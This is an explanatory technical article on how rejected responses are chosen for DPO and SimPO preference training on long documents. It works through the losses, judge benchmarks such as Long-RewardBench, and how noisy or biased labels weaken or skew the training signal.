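# Choosing rejected responses for preference training on long documents

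## How preference training works and what changes with long documents

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of ordinary text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. In preference training, which is part of this later stage, they take two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

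A person can usually read two answers to a short prompt and say which is worse. When the prompt contains a 300-page filing, checking either answer may mean reading the filing, so the people who build the training data need another way to get an answer they know is worse.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

The later stage usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this step as teaching format and the basis of instruction-following. Preference training comes next. It works on whole responses and, unlike supervised fine-tuning, also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Lambert calls its loss (the number training tries to minimize) contrastive because it depends on comparing examples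 rather than on each example alone.

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ ("win") and a rejected response $y_l$ ("lose"). In the standard method, the fine-tuned model writes two answers and a person picks the one they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert ones. This is much of the appeal of preference data, but the advantage largely disappears with long documents.

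### The DPO loss

Earlier methods used the pairs to train a separate reward model, which predicts human choices, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works with two copies of the language model. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the copy that training changes; $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. DPO gives each response $y$ an implicit reward, $r(y)$, and minimises a loss that depends on the difference, $m$, between the two rewards in a pair:

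$$r(y)=\beta\bigl(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr),\qquad m=r(y_w)-r(y_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability of producing the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$. It is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model.

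The implicit reward is thus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. The difference $m$ is the reward margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two responses' rewards. The full expression for the reward also contains the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. This term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference as long as both responses answer the same prompt. So even if a researcher working with long documents generates the two responses from different inputs, training must score both against the same input.

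The reference model serves as a baseline, so a response is not rewarded for having been probable from the start. It also limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, because a policy that moves too far can lose variety and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. When developers reuse pairs that another model wrote, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between model and data.

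On long inputs, the reference model may itself be the weak point. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from models built for short prompts and reports that such a model gives a poor distribution over answers when it reads a long document. Holding the policy close to that distribution preserves the wrong behaviour, so *LongPO* gives the reference model only the extract, the part of the document needed to answer.

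### One pair, before and after an update

Suppose a prompt contains a long safety regulation and asks for the pressure limit on a storage tank. The preferred response gives the correct limit and the condition under which it applies. The rejected response is fluent but wrong, and the model assigns it a higher probability than the preferred one. Both are 20 tokens long. The log-probabilities below are invented, and the "before" column also gives the reference model's values.

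| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability, preferred response | −60 | −58 |
| Policy's log-probability, rejected response | −40 | −46 |
| Change from reference, preferred response | 0 | +2 |
| Change from reference, rejected response | 0 | −6 |
| DPO reward margin (β = 0.1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.371 |

At the start, the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$. After the update, the margin is $0.1\times(2-(-6))=0.8$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.371$.

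Two features of this example matter for choosing rejected responses. First, the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred response had fallen to −62 and the rejected one to −50, the margin would still be 0.8 and the loss 0.371, but the model would be less likely to give the right answer than before training. Second, most of the improvement in the table came from lowering the rejected response's log-probability, so that response's content strongly affects what the model learns.

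The policy also still assigns a higher log-probability to the wrong answer, at −46 against −58. This is common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

### The SimPO loss

Average log-probability per token is close to the quantity that guides a model when it writes, so Meng and colleagues made it the reward, $s(y)$, in their loss:

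$$s(y)=\frac{\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\gamma\bigr)\bigr].$$

The length of a response in tokens is $|y|$, and $\gamma>0$ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward must exceed the rejected one's before the loss becomes small. The constant $\beta$ now only scales the rewards. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$. Dividing by length stops training from inflating the probability of long answers merely because a sum of log-probabilities over more tokens is lower.

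For the pair in the table, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the average log-probabilities before the update are −3.0 and −2.0, which gives a SimPO reward margin of −2.0 and a loss of about 2.58. After the update, the margin is −1.2 and the loss is about 1.87. The rejected response still has a much higher SimPO reward than the chosen one, whereas the DPO rewards are already in the right order.

SimPO has no reference model, which saves memory but removes the explicit limit on drift. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data instead, and report that the policy stayed close to its starting point in their experiments, which used ordinary chat prompts.

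### What a long document changes

Long-document tasks include answering a question about a report, summarising a novel, and combining facts from several papers. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,500 questions in English and Chinese, sorts these tasks into 11 kinds, including restoring the order of events and finding conflicting clauses in two contracts. Its documents run from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some tasks depend on a single passage, and others on passages scattered through the whole text. The models it compares on this point scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that depend on scattered passages.

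The decisive evidence is usually a tiny share of the input. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,550 questions on naturally occurring texts with a median length of 103,000 tokens. The supporting evidence took up a median of 0.66% of the text, or roughly 700 tokens in a document of median length. That figure includes the whole paragraphs and tables around the evidence, so the part needed to answer the question is often smaller. All the evidence sat in one continuous block in only 11% of cases. Qin and colleagues favoured questions that require several steps, so their set is probably harder than everyday use. Its texts are also well within the limits of current models, which accept up to a million tokens.

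Human labelling becomes expensive at these lengths. When people wrote LongBench Pro questions for 50 documents without help from a model, the time per question rose exponentially with document length. In *LongBench v2* (2024), an earlier test set, experts took a median of 8.3 minutes per multiple-choice question when the task was to learn something new from a long text, and they answered 63% correctly. At eight minutes each, 10,000 preference pairs would take more than 1,300 hours of expert time. That is probably an underestimate, since a labeller has to check every claim in two free-form answers. LongPO calls human annotation of long inputs impractical, and less reliable as the length grows.

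Long documents also increase memory use. Training software normally attaches a separate copy of the prompt to each response, so the model processes a 100,000-token document twice for one preferred and one rejected response, and once more for each additional rejected response. *LOGO* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for preference training on long documents, warns that one preferred and several rejected responses can easily exhaust a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The method therefore drops the reference model.

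Engineering has since eased this constraint. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, place both responses after a single copy of the prompt and block each from influencing the other. They measured training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on datasets of mostly short prompts. For a 100,000-token document with 500-token answers, their formula gives an ideal speedup of 1.99 times, so the second response would add almost no training time. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes computing the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance and reusing the stored results for the shared context, which helps most on long inputs. The document itself still has to fit in memory, but the computation needed for an additional response is now a much weaker reason to settle for a poor one than it was in 2024.

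### The selection problem

The problem of knowing which response is worse has proved harder to solve through engineering. In the LOGO paper of October 2024, Tang and colleagues wrote that models reading long inputs are prone to various misaligned responses, but "there is a lack of effective strategies (or models) to detect these misaligned outputs", which makes it very difficult to select preferred and rejected responses. They therefore trained against several rejected responses at once instead of looking for a single one with a known error.

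Tang and colleagues call a response "misaligned" if it does not do what the instruction asked or if it contains a hallucination, a statement that the document does not support. This meaning is narrower than in AI safety, where the word often suggests a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In one of their examples, the task is to find the slope of a line through two points, and the correct answer is 3. The response "Do you want to solve it step by step?" fails to follow the instruction, and a confident calculation that arrives at 6 is a hallucination.

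They also tried to define the two failures by rule, using the named entities (people, places and the like) in the question and the response. A response that shares no entity with the question counts as an instruction failure. One that shares some of them, including the main subject, but gives a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. They concede that such rules do not identify the failures reliably. Another of their examples is a question about the single best thing to do in both San Francisco and New York. The right answer, "eat a sandwich", contains neither city, so the rule would count it as an instruction failure. The rules can also miss real errors. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, study answers that turn a limit of 70 megapascals into 75, or "shall" into "should", even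 though every name in such an answer can be correct.

Tang and colleagues' initial claim is somewhat stronger than their appendix supports. There they write that identifying the failures accurately takes a strong model such as GPT-4 or a human assessor, which implies that detection was possible but expensive. They illustrate the failures but do not measure how often any detector misses them. The most defensible reading is that in 2024 nobody had a detector reliable and cheap enough to label long-document training pairs in bulk.

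Later measurements by an overlapping group suggest that the worry was justified. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as judges by asking each to pick the better of two answers. Once the context reached about 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The paper also shows that training a judge specifically for long inputs helps.

Wrong or uninformative pairs matter because training acts on whatever difference a pair contains, whether or not the researcher intended it. Over-optimisation occurs when the training objective keeps improving while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for separate reward models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied it in DPO and related methods.

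### Where rejected responses come from

Most methods for long documents obtain the rejected response in one of four ways. LOGO has the model answer from passages that have little or nothing to do with the question, and uses that answer as the rejected response. LongPO treats the model's answer from a short extract as preferred and its answer from the full document as rejected. Neither method requires anyone to judge individual answers. Both depend on worse reading conditions producing a worse answer. This is plausible on average but can fail for any given pair, for instance when the model handles the full document well.

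The usual approach for short prompts is to sample several answers from the model and score them. Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, had a small scoring model rate them, and paired the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. The Yi-Lightning developers sampled 16. An advantage of this method is that the answers come from the model itself, but it needs a judge, and Tang and colleagues said a trustworthy one was missing for long documents.

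The remaining option is to edit an answer. Liu and colleagues start from a correct answer about a set of regulations and change one detail, so they know that the rejected response is worse and where the error is. This requires a verified correct answer, though, and the planted error may not be one the model would make.

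## Why the worse answer to a long-document question is hard to identify

Every method of obtaining rejected responses depends on a reason to believe that one answer is worse than the other. Either somebody checks the pair, or the developer trusts the procedure that produced it. The worse answer is hard to identify with long documents, partly because reading them takes a lot of work and partly because the properties that make a rejected response useful in training also make its error hard to notice.

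### What a suitable rejected response must satisfy

A rejected response has to be worse given the whole document in the training prompt. Suppose that, in the storage-tank example, chapter 3 of the regulation sets one pressure limit and an annex sets a lower one for older tanks. A judge who stopped reading after chapter 3 would think an answer quoting that chapter was right and one quoting the annex was made up. This mistake is rarer with short prompts because the judge has normally read everything.

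The rejected response also has to be worse because of the error the developer wants to remove. If it gives the wrong limit and also stops mid-sentence, the policy can lower the loss by making unfinished sentences less likely, without learning anything about the regulation.

The model has to be reasonably likely to write the rejected response, or something close to it. Garbled text is worse than the right answer, but a competent model almost never writes it, so training the model to avoid it does little for users.

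Finally, length or style alone must not be enough to tell the two responses apart. If every preferred response in a dataset is one sentence long and every rejected one is a paragraph, the policy can widen the reward margin on every pair by becoming terse. This condition applies to the dataset more than to each pair, because a single long rejected response does little harm when other pairs have long preferred ones.

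The best rejected answer to train against has one plausible error and matches the correct answer in style and length, which also makes it the hardest to identify as worse. Answers that are easy to reject tend to be off-topic, malformed or oddly long, and the policy learns little about the document from them.

### Rules that count shared names

The easiest way to find bad answers would be to have a program apply a rule. Tang and colleagues tried rules based on shared names for LOGO and found them inadequate, for reasons that the examples in their paper illustrate.

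The rules would reject not only "Eat a sandwich" but also "3", the correct answer to the question about the slope of a line, which contains no name. A program that treats numbers as entities would find an overlap with the question, but only because 3 happens to be one of the coordinates. The wrong answer shares far more with the question because it repeats the coordinates. It correctly finds that the line rises by 6 but doesn't divide by the horizontal distance of 2.

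The definition of a hallucination is also circular. The rule was supposed to identify incorrect answers, but the definition requires that an answer be incorrect, so whoever applies it must already know which ones are.

Even the labels on the printed examples do not follow the rules consistently. One question asks why teachers should use student-centred activities in a "flipped classroom". A rejected response to it consists of a book reference and a notice that the reader needs a subscription. Tang and colleagues label this a hallucination, although it shares no name with the question and would be an instruction failure under the rule. They label another response an instruction failure, although it repeats the question's key terms almost word for word. Somebody probably assigned the labels by reading the responses.

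The examples differ widely in their value as training material. The subscription notice is worse than the preferred response, but its style makes that immediately obvious. The slope of 6 is a mistake that a model might well make. However, it is an arithmetic error, and the document states that the slope is 3, so it is unclear whether the pair teaches the policy to read more carefully or to finish a division. In the most instructive example, the question is why the narrator of a short story stops asking his father about some grapes. The reason given in the preferred response is an unpleasant encounter with an old lady, while in a rejected one it is that the father was not answering. Both sound reasonable, and only someone who has read the story can choose between them.

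Length is also a problem. The paper prints four training samples with two rejected responses each, and all eight rejected responses are longer than the preferred response to the same question. LOGO's loss averages over tokens, as SimPO's does, but the policy can still learn that shorter answers are preferred. Four illustrative samples can't show how common this pattern is in the full set of 12,000, but it would be easy to count how often it occurs.

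For future work, Tang and colleagues propose to try tools built for checking answers against retrieved passages.

### An answer can be right for the text the model saw

In LOGO, the model writes the rejected responses from irrelevant or only partly relevant passages. During training, the rejected and preferred responses follow the same context, which contains the relevant passages and some irrelevant ones. A rejected response that was correct for the passages it was written from can be incorrect for this training context.

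In one of the printed samples, the question is about the energy correlation between two infrared photons, and the preferred response is that if one photon has more energy than average, the other must have less. A rejected response states that "there is no mention of energy correlation between two infrared photons" and lists the subjects that the text does cover. If the model had seen only passages on those subjects, this response was accurate, and a good document assistant should respond that way. It becomes an error only when training puts it after a context that includes the missing passage. The pair then teaches the model not to call information absent when it is present, which is a sensible lesson.

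This works only if the shared context contains the passage. LOGO finds relevant passages by counting the entities they share with the question, though its appendix describes this kind of signal as inadequate for recognising errors. If the count misses the passage on energy, the response remains correct during training and the pair penalises the policy for answering honestly. The excerpts printed with the sample discuss measurements on Alice's and Bob's photons and do not mention energy. The passage may well be in the omitted text, but readers can't confirm this from the printed example.

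Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, isolate this dependence on context. They pair each question with two contexts, one that contains the information needed to answer and a copy with that information altered. A faithful model answers in the first case and abstains in the second. Across 39 models, the more common failure was answering when they should have abstained. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on, for example, answered 57% of the time when the context was insufficient and abstained 2% of the time when it was sufficient.

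Zhang and colleagues also trained models on different mixtures of answering and abstaining examples. More answering examples increased unsupported answers, and more abstaining examples made models abstain when they should have answered. When the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the context. These experiments used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, so applying the results to pairs is an inference. Still, if "the document does not say" appears only as a rejected response, the policy may learn that abstaining is always worse. A more careful dataset would also contain pairs in which abstaining is preferred, made from the same questions and documents with the key passage removed.

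### Long-RewardBench: testing models as judges

The alternative to picking the worse answer by a rule is to use a model that can read the document and judge the answers. The October 2025 LongRM paper by Tang and colleagues introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for such models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Each case takes a question, a context and a reference answer from an existing long-context dataset. Several language models write responses, and scores from an automatic metric suited to the task determine which response counts as better. The benchmark contains 1,000 pairs and 900 sets of two to four responses for the judge to rank. The pairs cover seven tasks. The largest are question answering (240 pairs) and summarisation (200), and the others are learning from examples in the prompt, safety, citation, code and mathematics.

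Half of the pairs in Long-RewardBench compare answers from two different models. In the other half, a single model wrote both answers, and the benchmark's builders degraded the input to get the worse one. They inserted 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text or cut 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the context. For question answering, they sometimes removed the documents that held the clues. The better response typically scores 40% to 80% higher on the metric. Long-RewardBench thus gets many of its worse answers in much the same way as LOGO gets its rejected responses, but it also uses the metric to check them.

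Tang and colleagues first tested four judges that write out their verdicts: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, and two models trained specifically for judging. The test covered questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 cases in each of seven length intervals. Below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and the best came close to 100% on the document questions. Accuracy fell below 50% at about 4,000 tokens, and none of the four recovered consistently at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did nearly as well as models almost nine times its size.

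On the full benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40.9, against 37.5 for random choice.

The researchers read the outputs and describe two common failures. In the first, the judge ignores the required output format or bases its verdict on something other than the context. In the second, its explanation contradicts its verdict, for instance by praising the response it marks as worse. Consistent with these failures, an analysis of the models' internal attention found that they attended too little to the passages that mattered most to the answer.

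### How much of the low score is bad judgement

These figures look like proof that models could not judge long-document answers in 2025. The paper's own tables suggest a more limited conclusion.

A judge that picks at random between two responses gets about half of them right, so a score of 0% on 150 two-way choices cannot come from guessing. Either the model reversed every verdict or, much more likely, it failed to produce verdicts that the scoring program could read, which the benchmark counts as errors. One baseline, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly in 49% to 60% of cases on each of the seven pair tasks, yet scored 0% when it had to rank two responses, which is the same decision in a different output format. Two other baselines, Gemma-2-27B and a judge based on the original Llama 3, scored 0% on everything from 16,000 tokens upwards because the prompts did not fit in their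 context windows of about 8,000 tokens.

Judges that output a number instead of text cannot break the format in this way, and at least one did much better. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 got about 72% of the pairs right before any training on long contexts, with the seven tasks weighted by number of cases.

The average for Gemini 2.5 Pro needs similar care because it combines pairs with the much harder task of ordering three or four responses. On pairs alone, the same weighting gives about 59%, with 84% on learning from examples and 37% on code. The random-choice baseline of 37.5 is also doubtful. It is based on counting a ranking only if the whole order is correct, which happens by chance one time in 24 with four responses. But the appendix defines the score as the share of positions the judge gets right, and a random ordering of four responses would get a quarter of them right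 on average. Random choice would then average about 43, above Gemini's 40.9.

The drop below 50% at 4,000 tokens also does not hold for the whole benchmark. Across all pair tasks, Llama-3.3-70B scored 75% at 4,000 tokens and 37% at 128,000. Qwen2.5-72B stayed above 57% at every length and reached 81% at 128,000, as did Gemini. The mix of tasks changes with length, so these scores are not evidence that longer inputs are easier to judge. However, they show that some general-purpose models were well above chance in 2025 and that the four judges in the first test were not representative.

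The labels can also be wrong. For summaries, the metric is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a response shares, in order, with a reference. Suppose the reference is "The pressure limit is 70 megapascals at room temperature". A response that changes only 70 to 75 matches eight of nine words and scores 0.89. The correct paraphrase "At room temperature, the tank may hold 70 megapascals" scores 0.33. The benchmark would therefore mark a judge wrong for correctly preferring the paraphrase. A large gap between the two scores doesn't make the label reliable here, because the gap favours the wrong response. The effect should be weaker in real summaries, which are longer than one sentence, but a single wrong figure in a long summary changes ROUGE-L even less.

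The LongRM results are good evidence that off-the-shelf models giving written verdicts were too unreliable to label long-document pairs in 2025, but weaker evidence of how well those models could tell good answers from bad.

### Judging the short version and training on the long one

Tang and colleagues then trained better judges with a method that doesn't need a reliable judge of long inputs. They first extract the passages that matter for the verdict. A strong model judges the responses from this short extract, where it is more reliable. They then put the other passages back until the context reaches the target length, up to 128,000 tokens, and train a smaller judge to give the same verdict on the longer context.

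A second stage deals with contradictory explanations. Several strong models score each response separately, then the better response is chosen by vote. The training pairs contrast an explanation that fits the majority verdict with explanations that do not. The researchers drop cases where the models reach no clear consensus.

After both stages of training, Qwen3-8B rose from 31.3 to 43.9 on the full benchmark. Its score on pairs rose only from 54% to 60% at 4,000 tokens, but from 25% to 87% at 128,000. An older 7-billion-parameter judge went from 1% to 64% at 128,000 tokens after the first stage alone. Both models scored far below chance at that length before training, so gains this large suggest that the training mostly taught them to produce a usable verdict on a long input. That skill is useful, but it differs from noticing a changed figure.

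Tang and colleagues tested whether a better judge produces a better policy. They had Llama-3.1-8B write two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, let a judge pick one, and fine-tuned the model on the picks. With the original short-context judge, the model's average on an existing set of long-document tasks fell slightly, from 35.0 to 34.6. With the retrained judge, it rose to 35.9. Qwen3-8B started at 37.8 and scored 37.5 with the original judge and 38.0 with the retrained one. The direction is the same for both models, but the differences are small, and the experiment trained only on the chosen answers, not the rejected ones.

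The short-to-long method depends on finding the right passages. If the search misses the annex that lowers the limit, the strong model gives a confident verdict based on incomplete evidence. The padding step may then add the annex back to the context without anyone revisiting the verdict. The judge's training data would then contain the same mismatch as the photon example.

### Judges in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested newer judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 81% right without reasoning and 83% with it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% and 72%. GPT-5.6's accuracy did not decline steadily as contexts got longer, although only 17 of the pairs were in the longest group. Part of the improvement over 2025 may come from the output format, since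 these judges gave only a verdict and a probability, and so could not write an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

Opus was the most accurate judge in the study on JudgeBench, a set of short but difficult correctness judgements, scoring 95%. Surprisingly, it came nine points or more behind GPT-5.6 on the long pairs. Opus may handle long inputs less well, or the ROUGE-style labels may penalise a judge that looks past the wording, in which case all these models are more accurate than they appear. Checking by hand the pairs on which the two models disagree would help settle this.

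Small judges still have trouble with long inputs. Kev-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that returns a probability without writing any text, scored 78% at 4,000 tokens and 59% at 8,000. Subramanian recommends retrieving the relevant passages before asking a judge of this size a question, which is also the LongRM approach.

The study also measured how far style misleads a judge. On RM-Bench, a test with short prompts, GPT-5.6 was right 92% of the time when the better response was more elaborate and 84% of the time when the worse response was more elaborate. Haiku's accuracy dropped from 86% to 71%. A developer who labels pairs with such a judge will too often mark the more elaborate answer as preferred, which violates the condition that style should not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Giving the judge a reference answer almost eliminated the effect for one model, Jev,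 which scored about 90% in both cases.

Reference answers help in other settings too. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents over long records of their actions, a judge and human annotators were each given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and their labels agreed on 92.67% of 300 cases. The task was manageable because neither the judge nor the annotators had to read the long record. But whoever writes the reference answer still needs to know what the whole document says.

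A model judge's accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared prompts for judging the factual accuracy of long answers, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ground truth ranged from 63% to 78%. A judge given the document may still rely on what it learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that it is unclear how much model judges use the information in their context. Developers who need labels for regulations or contracts should therefore test a judge on those documents, with the prompt they plan to use, before relying on a benchmark score.

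### Human review has its own blind spot

Most of this work evaluates model judges against human labels. On some tasks the two agree closely. The best evidence that judging is still feasible with long inputs comes from *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark of long inputs that combine text and images. *MMLongCite* reports agreement above 0.83 among three human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between the humans and a model judge on correctness reached 0.94.

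Results on legal reasoning are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models matched 96% to 98% of human yes-or-no labels for whether something occurs, but their quality grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The models were also consistent with one another, which is a concern for any method that labels pairs by a vote among models, because a vote doesn't remove the errors they share.

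These results suggest that a developer should ask a judge narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether the response states the limit given in the annex, because overall quality is much harder to agree on.

Humans also overlook the sort of error that makes a good rejected response. Benchmarks of summary accuracy normally assume that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five language models judge each sentence of a summary separately, combined the judgments either by averaging them or by applying the strict rule, and compared both results with the label human annotators had given the whole summary. On two of four benchmarks, the average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the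 five. The annotators seem to have accepted summaries that were mostly right.

A manual check supports this. All five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported in 2% to 40% of human-approved summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked a sample of those sentences against the source and found that between 50% and 89% were unsupported. The samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences per benchmark, and the summaries averaged only two to eight sentences.

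A reviewer labeling preference pairs may well approve both a correct answer and one that changes a single figure, or choose the more fluent one. Checking sentence by sentence should help, but it takes longer as the answer and the document grow. Fatigue and tone probably make errors harder to notice. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites earlier work in which an assertive style affected how many factual errors people noticed.

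### What wrong labels cost

How accurate does a judge have to be? For the DPO loss, a short calculation gives a useful first answer. Suppose that the judge puts the better response on the preferred side with probability $p$, that its mistakes are random, and that $m$ is the reward margin between the truly better and the truly worse response. With probability $p$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, whose slope is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. With probability $1-p$ the labels are swapped and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-m)$, whose slope is $+\sigma(m)$. The expected slope is

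$$-p\,(1-\sigma(m))+(1-p)\,\sigma(m)=-(p-\sigma(m)).$$

Training starts at $m=0$, where $\sigma(m)=\tfrac12$ and the expected slope is $-(p-\tfrac12)$. Perfect labels would give a slope of $-\tfrac12$, so label errors multiply the expected gradient by $2p-1$. A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore gives a fifth of the expected gradient that perfect labels would, and a judge that is right 50% of the time gives none.

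In the same formula, the expected slope reaches zero when $\sigma(m)=p$, at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Above that margin, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones and push it back down. In the storage tank example, one update took the margin to 0.8, but a judge with 60% accuracy supports an average margin of only about 0.4.

| Judge's accuracy | Share of the clean gradient left at zero margin | Margin at which the expected gradient vanishes | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
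|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.41 | about 25 times as many |
| 73% | 46% | 0.99 | 4.7 times |
| 81% | 62% | 1.45 | 2.6 times |
| 93% | 86% | 2.59 | 1.4 times |

The last column estimates how many pairs are needed at each accuracy for the average gradient to stand out equally well from the random variation between pairs, a number that grows roughly as $1/(2p-1)^2$. The accuracies of 73% and 81% are those of Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 on Long-RewardBench, and 93% is close to that of the judge with a reference answer in *AMA-Bench*. On this estimate, moving from a poor judge to a current one reduces the number of pairs needed far more than any further improvement would. Judges may be less accurate on answers sampled from the same model, which are often much closer in quality than the two answers in a Long-RewardBench pair, chosen to differ widely.

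The calculation describes averages over many similar pairs. A large policy can also memorise individual pairs, including mislabelled ones, and the margin on the mislabelled pairs then keeps growing in the wrong direction. SimPO has the same ratio of $2p-1$ at zero margin, but it has no reference model to set the starting margin to zero, so the initial loss of signal varies from pair to pair.

The assumption that mistakes are random is the weakest part. Suppose a judge that favours long answers is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 30% of the time when it is shorter. If both situations are equally common, the judge's accuracy is 60%, and the signal in favour of correct answers is a fifth of what it should be. The judge also prefers the longer answer in 80% of all pairs, so by the same formula the signal in favour of length is $2\times0.8-1$, or three fifths. Training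 on this dataset would push the policy towards long answers three times as strongly as towards correct ones, and collecting more pairs from the same judge would not change the proportion.

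## How a badly chosen rejected response distorts the update

A correctly labeled preference pair can still harm the model. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of two whole responses without identifying what is wrong with the rejected one, so training lowers the probability of everything in it, including its true sentences and its style. Some of the lost probability can go to answers outside the pair.

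### The DPO gradient

For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so their derivatives are zero. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the preferred response's log-probability and the second lowers the rejected one's. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

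At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every pair has the weight $\beta/2$, however good or bad its rejected response is. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight then shrinks so slowly that training keeps suppressing a response long after the model has practically stopped writing it. In the storage-tank example, the update made the rejected response about 400 times less probable and brought the margin to 0.8. Since $\sigma(-0.8)\approx0.31$, the pair kept 62% of its initial weight.

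### Why an improbable rejected response can dominate

Equal weights on the two log-probabilities do not mean equal weights on the probabilities themselves. The derivative of $\log\pi$ is $1/\pi$, so

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)},\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

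Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, base their analysis of the loss on this difference. In their example, the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. A small cut in the rejected probability then reduces the loss four times as fast as an equal rise in the preferred one. Once the rejected probability has fallen to 0.01, the cut reduces the loss at least 40 times as fast, unless the preferred response has lost probability too. If the rejected probability goes to zero, so does the loss, as long as the preferred probability is not zero.

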